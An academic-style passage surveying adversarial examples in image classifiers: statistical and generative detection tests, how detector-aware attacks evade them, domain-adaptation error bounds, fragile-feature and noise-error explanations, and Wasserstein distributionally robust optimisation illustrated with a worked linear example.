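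Grosse and colleagues repeated each test 200 times to find the set size at which the test rejected every time. On MNIST, 50 images were enough for FGSM at a budget of 0.275. An attack that alters about 16 pixels per image required 100. An attack on decision trees, which alters about one pixel, went undetected even with 500 images. The test also worked with 10 to 50 inputs on Android malware and on medical data.

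Changes other than attacks can also produce a high MMD. In the same experiments, mirroring the digits raised it from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than FGSM did at a budget of 0.07.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that this result did not hold for a better attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The attack was not designed to evade the test, but 100 MNIST images were still not enough to detect it. On CIFAR-10, the test failed even with all 10,000 images in the test set.

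*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) traced this failure to how earlier researchers had used the test. Their kernel compared raw pixels, which measures similarity between photographs poorly, and they had not tuned it to the data. Their random splitting also assumed independent inputs, but an attacker may make several altered versions of one photograph.

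Their version compares images by the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The classifier computes its answer from these values, so an attack that changes the answer must also change the values. They tuned the kernel on part of the suspect data, tested on the rest, and replaced random splitting with a method that allows for dependent inputs. On sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images, this test detected six kinds of attack more often than any earlier test they compared it with.

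The test still needs a fair number of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured its power, the share of attacked sets it detects, using PGD at a budget of 4/255. It detected 83% of sets of 50 images but only 29% of sets of 10. Their own test detected every set of 10. It looks for two other signs of an attack: a change in how widely the second-to-last layer's values spread across a set of images, and a change in how those values respond to a little random noise added to each image.

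All of these tests apply to a batch of images and do not show which ones were attacked. They also detect attacks less often when the attacker hides a few altered images among clean ones. When 40 of 50 images were clean, the new test's detection rate fell to 35%. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a harmless shift can trigger the test if it changes the same quantities as an attack.

### Low likelihood under a generative model

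To judge images one at a time, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable a whole image is. It predicts each pixel value from those before it, row by row, and multiplies the predicted probabilities:

$$p_{\text{CNN}}(X) = \prod_i p_{\text{CNN}}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Researchers trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images only. They then attacked a separate classifier, which had 92% accuracy on clean images, by changing pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255. The PixelCNN typically assigned the attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean training and test images, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

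For a new image $X'$, they turned the likelihood into a p-value by ranking it among the $N$ training images:

$$p = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{CNN}}(X_i) \le p_{\text{CNN}}(X')\big]\Big)$$

An image that the PixelCNN rates as less likely than all 50,000 training images gets a p-value of 1 in 50,001. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the PixelCNN generalises well, but those of attacked images clearly were not. Song and colleagues concluded that attacked images fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift. They compared this to training a classifier on MNIST and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

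Their control experiment weakens this explanation. Random changes of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood, but did not harm accuracy as much. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share. If so, low likelihood alone does not cause the errors, which depend on the direction of the change, as in the worked example.

Song and colleagues also built a defence, PixelDefend, on this idea. Before classification, it changes each pixel value within a small range to make the image more probable, which should bring it back towards the training distribution. They reported 46% accuracy for an ordinary classifier protected this way, at a budget of about 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on the purifier and classifier together, which Song and colleagues had considered too difficult to carry out. The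 attack cut accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend also added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. So the classifier also errs on images that the purifier has just made more probable.

### Attacked inputs as rare members of the distribution

Tian and Mao describe two views of attacked inputs. The in-distribution view places them inside the support of the data distribution but at low density, meaning that the clean distribution could produce them but almost never does. The other view places them off the data manifold. Both can be true, because if real photographs contain a little noise, an image can be slightly off the manifold and still inside the support.

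However, it is not always clear which view an explanation belongs to. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with rational numbers sounds like the in-distribution view, but Tian and Mao list it under the out-of-distribution view.

Tian and Mao themselves adopt a precise version of the in-distribution view. They suppose that nature first draws an input $X$ from an ideal distribution on which the correct label is stable under small noise. It then adds random noise, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value, and keeps the label of $X$. The result is what the learner sees:

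$$(X + \rho,\; h^*(X)), \qquad \rho \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^d$$

Here $h^*$ is the true labelling rule and $d$ is the number of pixel values. In Tian and Mao's analysis, an attack also ends within $\varepsilon$ of the noise-free $X$, so chance noise could produce any attacked image, but is very unlikely to. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise matches the direction of a given attack in all 3,072 values with probability $2^{-3072}$, so no test set would ever contain an example. This is an assumption they make to prove a bound, not a finding about real photographs.

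An attack that starts from the noisy image and moves by a further $\varepsilon$ can end up $2\varepsilon$ from $X$, which is outside the range of the noise and possibly outside the support. Whether attacked photographs are in the support therefore depends on unobservable details of the distribution.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied the surface instead. They used synthetic images whose surface they knew exactly, and for real images of characters, clothing and faces they approximated it with a generative model. Such a model $g$ turns a short code $z$ into an image. An attacker who changes the code and not the pixels stays on the surface:

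$$\max_{\|\zeta\| \le \eta} L\big(f(g(z + \zeta)),\, y\big)$$

These attacks succeeded too, so adversarial examples can lie on the surface. Stutz and colleagues argue that such examples are generalisation errors, because they are images of the kind the classifier should have learned to label. Classifiers that generalised better had fewer of them, and training on them improved accuracy on clean test images. Ordinary pixel-by-pixel attacks did leave the surface, and robustness to those was not related to clean accuracy in the same way.

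This limits what the in-distribution view can explain. More clean data should reduce errors on the surface, but it gives a learner little information about the directions that lead off it. Errors inside the support can still matter a lot if they are close to many inputs. In the worked example, the classifier mislabels inputs with a total probability of 0.2%, but the attacker can reach them from 56% of all inputs.

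### Attacks that also target the detector

If attacked inputs had to look different from clean ones, an attacker could not hide the difference. Carlini and Wagner tried to hide it from ten detectors described in seven papers. Some detectors were networks trained to recognise attacks, and others used statistics of the pixels or of the classifier's inner layers.

To evade a detector, they added it to the attacker's objective:

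$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big)$$

The term $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards a chosen wrong label, and $\ell_D$ is positive when the detector would flag the image. The constant $c$ weights both terms against the size of the change to the image. The exact form varied, and the hardest part was finding one that gradient descent could optimise. In the table, the first result is for an attacker who ignores the detector, and the last column is for one who has full knowledge of it.

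| Detector | Images | Attacks detected when the attacker ignores it | Average ℓ2 change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacked inputs | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Answers that vary when parts of the network are switched off at random | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1.1, about five times larger |

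The detector in the last row was the hardest to evade. It still detected 60% of the attacks in a first attempt at evasion, and the attacker reached a 98% success rate only after redesigning the objective. The changes were imperceptible, but their average size of 1.1 is more than twice the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so an attacker held to that budget would have found evasion much harder. Part of the size comes from aiming at a chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

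Two of the other detectors bear on the meanings of "out of distribution". One used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and least. On MNIST, attacked digits varied in directions where clean digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always blank in clean digits and which the attack had made slightly grey. The last 74 of the 784 directions account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training digits, so clean digits lie almost exactly on a flat surface, and the attack had moved them off it. But attacks limited to the main directions stay on that surface, and these still fooled the classifier while the detector missed them. On CIFAR-10, even attacks without this limit produced no detectable difference from clean images.

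The other detector estimated the density of an image's values in the last hidden layer, on the theory that attacked images fall in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to raise it.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically separates attacked images from natural ones. Their experiments are consistent with the total variation bound, under which a successful attack must change the distribution, but they show that the change need not appear in the statistic a defender has chosen. Attacks designed only to fool the classifier typically leave a detectable trace, but an attack can succeed without leaving one.

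Tests on batches have fared better against such attackers. Gao and colleagues tried to fool the classifier and their test together. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them. Zhou and colleagues found that an attack on the measure of spread cut its detection rate on sets of 10 images from 100% to 19%. Their combined test still detected a similar attack 82% of the time with 10 images and 99.8% of the time with 20. Each team designed its own attacks, and a later attack may do better, as happened with several earlier detectors.

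Attacked inputs are harder to detect one at a time. Zhou and colleagues cite a theoretical result that doing so is nearly as hard as classifying them robustly. The worked example illustrates the connection between the two tasks. The strong feature and the sum of the weak ones usually have the same sign on clean data and opposite signs after the attack. A detector that flags opposite signs catches 94% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones.

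This detector is hard to evade. To fool the classifier without being flagged, the attacker must make both signs wrong, which is possible for only 3.5% of inputs because a budget of 0.2 can rarely change the sign of the strong feature. For the same reason, the strong feature alone would classify 96.4% of inputs correctly under attack, so anyone able to build this detector could have built a robust classifier instead.

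## Why low error on clean data does not carry over to attacked data

If an attack produces a new distribution, a short argument seems to explain why accurate networks fail on it:

1. Training gives a classifier $h$ low error on the clean distribution $P$.
2. The attack replaces $P$ with a different distribution, $P'_h$.
3. Nothing in training ties the error on $P'_h$ to the error on $P$.
4. So the error on $P'_h$ may be high.

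Tests on fresh clean images support the first premise, and the second holds for every successful attack. The third is doubtful, because an existing theory relates the errors on two distributions. The conclusion is also weak, because it allows for a high error, whereas a standard network gets every attacked image wrong.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a learner who has labelled data from a source distribution $S$ but wants low error on a target distribution $T$. For two classes and any classifier $h$ in a class $H$, they proved that

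$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S, T) + \lambda$$

The last term is the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[R_S(g) + R_T(g)]$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ does well on both. The middle term measures how different the two distributions look to classifiers in $H$:

$$d(S, T) = 2\max_{g,\,g' \in H}\Big|\Pr_S[g \ne g'] - \Pr_T[g \ne g']\Big|$$

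This divergence is large when two classifiers usually agree on one distribution and usually disagree on the other. A learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Estimating $\lambda$ usually takes some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $g^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $g^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Moving from the target to the source changes the probability of disagreement by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which has probability at most $R_S(h) + R_S(g^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound, and the same steps work for more than two classes.

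Now let the source be $P$ and the target $P'_h$. For photographs and a small budget, $\lambda$ should be small if $H$ is rich enough, since people can label most clean and attacked images correctly. But the divergence is close to its maximum. Suppose $h$ is a standard network with 5% clean error and 100% robust error, and $g$ is a classifier that is right on nearly all images of both kinds. The two disagree on about 5% of clean images and nearly all attacked ones, so half the divergence is about 0.95. Adding the 5% source error brings the bound to about 100%, so it excludes no possible error rate. The divergence is this large even though each pixel moves by only 8/255, because it depends on how classifiers react to a change, not on the size of the change.

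The result is similar in the running example, where the sign of the strong feature and the sign of the sum of the weak ones disagree on 4% of clean inputs and 94% of attacked ones, so half the divergence is about 0.9 or more. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 2.3% on clean data and 3.6% on attacked data, so $\lambda$ is just under 6%. The bound on the original classifier's error under attack is therefore about 96%, and its actual error is 55.6%.

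Ben-David and colleagues fix both distributions before the learner picks a classifier, so the divergence and $\lambda$ are constants, and lowering the source error lowers the whole bound. Under attack, the target distribution depends on the classifier $h$, so both terms change with $h$. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 2.3%, against 0.2% for the original. But an attacker gains nothing by moving the weak features, so the distribution the attack induces is at a total variation distance of only 8% from the clean one. The bound for this classifier is at most 11%, against 96% for the original. In this case, a learner who minimises clean error chooses the original, which has the far worse bound.

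A small $\lambda$ is also less informative than usual, because the classifier that does well on both distributions may still fail under an attack designed against it. The bound has little practical use here, because attacked images keep their labels, so anyone who has the images can measure the error directly.

The third premise therefore survives in a modest form: low clean error guarantees nothing useful about attacked inputs.

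### Random changes do little harm

The guarantee is missing under any change of distribution, including many that classifiers handle well, so its absence does not explain the errors on attacked data. In the running example, random changes of ±0.2 to each feature barely affected accuracy, whereas the attack cut it to 44.4%.

The size of the distribution shift alone does not explain the loss of accuracy under attack. Fresh random changes to every input partly average out, so they may shift the distribution less than the attack does, but a fixed random pattern can shift it exactly as far. Suppose one coin toss per feature decides whether to add or subtract 0.2, and the resulting pattern across all 401 features is applied to every input. Accuracy typically stays near 99.7%, because the random signs mostly cancel in the score, which changes by about 0.6. The attack chooses all 401 signs to lower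 the score, which falls by 8.4.

Neural networks, too, withstand random changes far better than changes chosen to fool them. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the geometry behind this. In a plot of a network's decisions along two random directions from an image, the decision boundary appears far away, but it is very close in some other direction.

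Models trained on clean data are accurate on many shifted distributions, even though no theorem guarantees it. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why perturbing an image in a few directions is so harmful, and why nearly every image has such a direction.

Part of the answer seems to be that attacks leave the training distribution. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled visual task in which they could approximate training on infinite data. The network's ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to the data manifold reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise, which spreads the data into the space around the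 manifold, had a similar effect. So even with nearly unlimited clean data, the network made errors in places that the data did not reach. But this does not explain why it was wrong there in some directions and right in most others.

### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that harmful directions exist because they carry real information about the labels of clean images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed change:

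$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the running example, the strong feature meets both conditions, while the weak features meet only the first. Ordinary training treats the two kinds alike because its loss depends only on how well they predict the labels of clean data.

To find out whether photographs contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, picked a target class, and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match. A person looking through this training set would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat" and think the label was wrong. The researchers trained a new network on the set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

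| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from what people see will call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, so it learned a good deal from the small alterations, and what it learned also holds for ordinary photographs. The running example shows a weaker version of this effect. The classifier retrained on attacked data had 44% accuracy on clean data, and would have had 56% if the attacked data had carried the opposite labels.

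Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

If this explanation is right, the third premise is misleading in another way. Training does link the two errors, but some of the features that lower clean error can raise error on attacked data, because an attacker can change them to indicate the wrong class. The explanation would also account for why attacks often transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. The better an architecture learned from the altered images, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

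Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the new networks might have learned partly from faint traces of robust features in the alterations. Goh calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88% when the targets were random. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this can happen, but answered that the fixed-target version controls for it because its robust features point to the wrong class.

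*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) describes a network trained on unaltered images that all had wrong labels. It too generalised to the original test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues do not see this as a conflict. They argue that if a model wrongly labels a horse on green grass as a frog, a second model trained on that label still learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. In their view, the altered images pass on useful features in the same way.

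*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raises a more serious objection, because it produced harmful changes without useful features. Nakkiran attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring that ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still label the images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the altered images had the same effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, test accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. The new network had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

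Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a deep network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here, the vulnerability came from overfitting, not from anything useful in the data.

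Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile features. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks exploit fragile features and how often they exploit bugs of a single network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starts and compared the four networks' average output on the original and altered images. If it barely changed, they counted the attack as a bug. With the cutoff set at a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes, 64% of successful PGD attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 37%. These figures cover only the attacks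 PGD finds, and Nakkiran found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255 by searching for them. Still, the figures suggest that standard attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit fragile features at the usual budget.

The opposite experiment, removing the fragile features, has been less successful. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to construct images that contain mainly the features it relies on. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was somewhat robust. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. But at 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 again changed features that other networks trained on the same images also used. Crawford and colleagues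 conclude that networks can build new fragile features from data meant to contain only robust ones.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the few errors that random noise does cause. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image $x_0$, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, at a distance $d$ from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. An error occurs when this variable exceeds $d$, so $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and therefore

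$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the noise gets longer as pixels are added, with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that length is 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

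The running example has a flat boundary, so the formula holds exactly. An average input is 2.83 from the boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each feature has a typical length of 24, but would cause an error on that input only 1% of the time.

Networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. Single images can also deviate a lot. One ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.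 But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also gives a limit that holds for any network. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape does better for the same error rate. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so making noisy images much safer from attack would require fewer errors in noise.

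This makes attacks less mysterious, because harmful directions can exist even when random changes are almost harmless. It doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise, and these errors are hard to eliminate. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images reached 99.9% accuracy on its training data but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. Robustness to attacks can also improve without robustness to noise. This happened with an adversarially trained MNIST network, and Ford and colleagues attribute it to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

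The formula and the fragile features are compatible. In the running example, the weak features tilt the boundary towards the data, and the formula gives the resulting distance between the two.

### The size of the set a network accepts

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a different geometric cause. Instead of looking at the boundary near an image, they studied the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class $c$, which they call its perceptual manifold:

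$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

If this set spreads through nearly all of image space, every image will be close to it, including images of other classes. To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of $c$, stopping as soon as it passed 0.9. They measured the spread of the samples by the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

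$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and $D$ if they vary equally in all directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

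CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images whose match with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" scored at least 0.6. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters did as well as a meaningful phrase. The samples looked like noise. However, real photographs usually score only about 0.3, so the sampled set leaves out most of the images that CLIP would match with the phrase in normal use.

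Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of the set of images it accepted for each class tended to be, and the further those sets tended to be from random points. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the sampled images began to look like recognisable horses, dogs or deer. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone would not explain this, because robust networks compress the whole set of images they accept rather than just ignoring certain features.

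It is less clear whether high dimension causes the fragility. Salvatore and colleagues argue that it does using a model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid in a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, which is still far more than the squared distance of about 3 that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover. In real networks the distance falls further than in the model, towards zero for the highest dimensions, so something besides dimension must be bringing the sets closer.

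The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all directions, and a million noise images would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063 before any optimisation. If a network is so easy to fool that the search stops after a few small steps, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near that value. The search has to go further on a robust network, so it can change the samples more. If so, the ratio is high because the network is easy to fool, and the correlation with robust accuracy would appear even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

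The comparison with natural images has a similar weakness. The network's set contains every image it accepts as a cat, but the natural images are only the photographs in a dataset. People also recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, so the set of images they would call cats is larger than the set of cat photographs. The network's set still differs from people's, since nobody would call the noise samples cats, but the difference is probably smaller than the one measured.

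Some networks are fairly robust despite a very high dimension. One of the 18 has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratio for frogs is 3,016, almost as high as that of the standard network, which has no robustness. The running example is more extreme. The original classifier and the one that uses only the strong feature both accept half of the input space for each label, so their accepted sets have the same shape and dimension. The second classifier is still far more robust because its boundary has a different direction.

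High dimension could still contribute to fragility in deep networks. We can't tell from the 18 networks, because none of them was trained to have a low dimension, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A better test would be to shrink the accepted sets by some other method and see whether robustness improves.

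## Robust learning as protection against a set of distributions

In the running example, retraining on attacked data led to a cycle because the attacker answered each new classifier with a new distribution. A learner can avoid the cycle by fixing a set of distributions in advance, large enough to contain whatever the attacker might produce against any classifier. The learner then looks for the classifier with the lowest risk on the worst member of the set:

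$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(h)$$

This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that financial economists use the same criterion to make decisions under several competing probability models.

How well robust learning protects against attacks depends on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$. A short list of named attacks would leave out any that nobody had thought of, while a very large set would make the learner guard against shifts that no attacker can cause. For an attacker who may change each input by up to $\varepsilon$, the set that fits exactly contains the distributions within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, where distance measures how far probability has to move.

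### The Wasserstein distance

Think of $P$ as a pile of sand spread over the space of labelled inputs, and of $Q$ as another pile with the same total weight. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand to carry from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs $(z, z')$ in which $z$ follows $P$ and $z'$ follows $Q$. Write $z = (x, y)$ and $z' = (x', y')$. The cost of moving $z$ to $z'$ is

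$$d(z, z') = \begin{cases} \|x - x'\| & \text{if } y = y' \\ \infty & \text{if } y \ne y' \end{cases}$$

The infinite cost rules out any plan that changes labels. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ belongs to the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,d(z, z')^p\,]\big)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, the longest moves count for more. In the limit only the longest one matters:

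$$W_\infty(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{(z, z') \sim \pi} d(z, z')$$

The maximum here ignores pairs with zero probability. Suppose $P$ puts all its probability at 0, and $Q$ puts 90% at 0 and 10% at 1. Then $W_1 = 0.1$, $W_2 = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ and $W_\infty = 1$.

Total variation distance ignores how far inputs move, so it can be large even when $W_\infty$ is small. The attack in the running example moves the data by 95% of the maximum total variation distance, but by only 0.2 in $W_\infty$, because no feature of any input changes by more than 0.2. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, point out a related problem with ambiguity sets that compare probabilities input by input, such as those that use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A distribution in such a set can reweight the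 inputs that $P$ already produces but cannot add new ones, and an attack may well create inputs outside the support of $P$.

### Robust risk as the worst risk in a ball

The $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W_\infty(P, Q) \le \varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, and Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, proved that a classifier's robust risk equals its worst ordinary risk over this ball:

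$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(h(x'), y)\Big] = \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q) \le \varepsilon} R_Q(h)$$

The first half of the proof shows that the right side is at least as large as the left. The attack that induces the distribution $P'_h$ is a transport plan that keeps every label and moves no input further than $\varepsilon$, so $P'_h$ is in the ball. The classifier's ordinary risk on $P'_h$ is its robust risk, so the worst risk in the ball is at least that large.

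For the other half, take any $Q$ in the ball. Some plan $\pi$ turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any input further than $\varepsilon$, so each $x'$ is one of the substitutes that the threat model permits for its partner $x$. The loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the largest loss among those substitutes. Averaging over the plan gives

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\ell(h(x'), y)\,] \le \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x''-x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(h(x''), y)\Big]$$

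No distribution in the ball therefore has a higher risk than the robust risk.

The result depends on some technical conditions. The optimal plan may exist only as the limit of a sequence of plans, and both papers show that this limit is a valid plan. There must also be a regular way to choose the worst substitute. Khim and Loh guarantee this by assuming that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. Pydi and Jog let the attacker choose substitutes at random. They observe that earlier versions of the result, including the one by Tu and colleagues, assumed without proof that a regular choice exists.

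Unlike $P'_h$, the ball depends only on $P$ and $\varepsilon$, so it stays fixed when the learner changes the classifier. It contains the attack-induced distribution of every classifier. The min-max problem of adversarial training is thus DRO with a $W_\infty$ ball as the ambiguity set. The ball also contains small natural shifts, such as faint sensor noise that stays within the budget, but larger ones, such as fog, usually fall outside it.

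### The best classifier in the running example

The running example is simple enough to solve this problem exactly. Khim and Loh show that the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget lowers a linear classifier's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. With weights $w$ and class means $\pm\mu$, accuracy under attack is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \mu_j - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}\right)$$

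For positive weights, the numerator is $\sum_j w_j(\mu_j - \varepsilon)$, as if the attacker had shrunk every mean by $\varepsilon$. Without an attack, the best weights are the means, so here they are the shrunken means. A weight should never go below zero, however, because the attacker would then push that feature the other way. The solution is

$$w_j = \max(\mu_j - \varepsilon,\, 0)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the strong feature gets a weight of $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$. The weak features, whose mean is only 0.1, all get zero. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and has an accuracy of $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ on clean data and $\Phi(1.8) = 96.4\%$ under attack.

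No classifier, linear or not, is more robust than this one. The attacker can lower the strong feature's mean to $1.8y$ and use only half the budget on each weak feature, which brings that feature's mean to exactly zero. The resulting distribution is in the ball, and its weak features are pure noise. Even the best classifier for that distribution gets only 96.4% right, so no classifier can have a higher robust accuracy. Retraining on this distribution would produce the same classifier, so the cycle would stop. In the original cycle, the attacker always pushed the weak features' means past zero, which made those features useful to the next classifier.

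Robustness raises clean error about tenfold here because the learner gives up 400 features that together predict the label as well as the strong feature does. More data would not help, since the calculation assumes that the learner already knows $P$.

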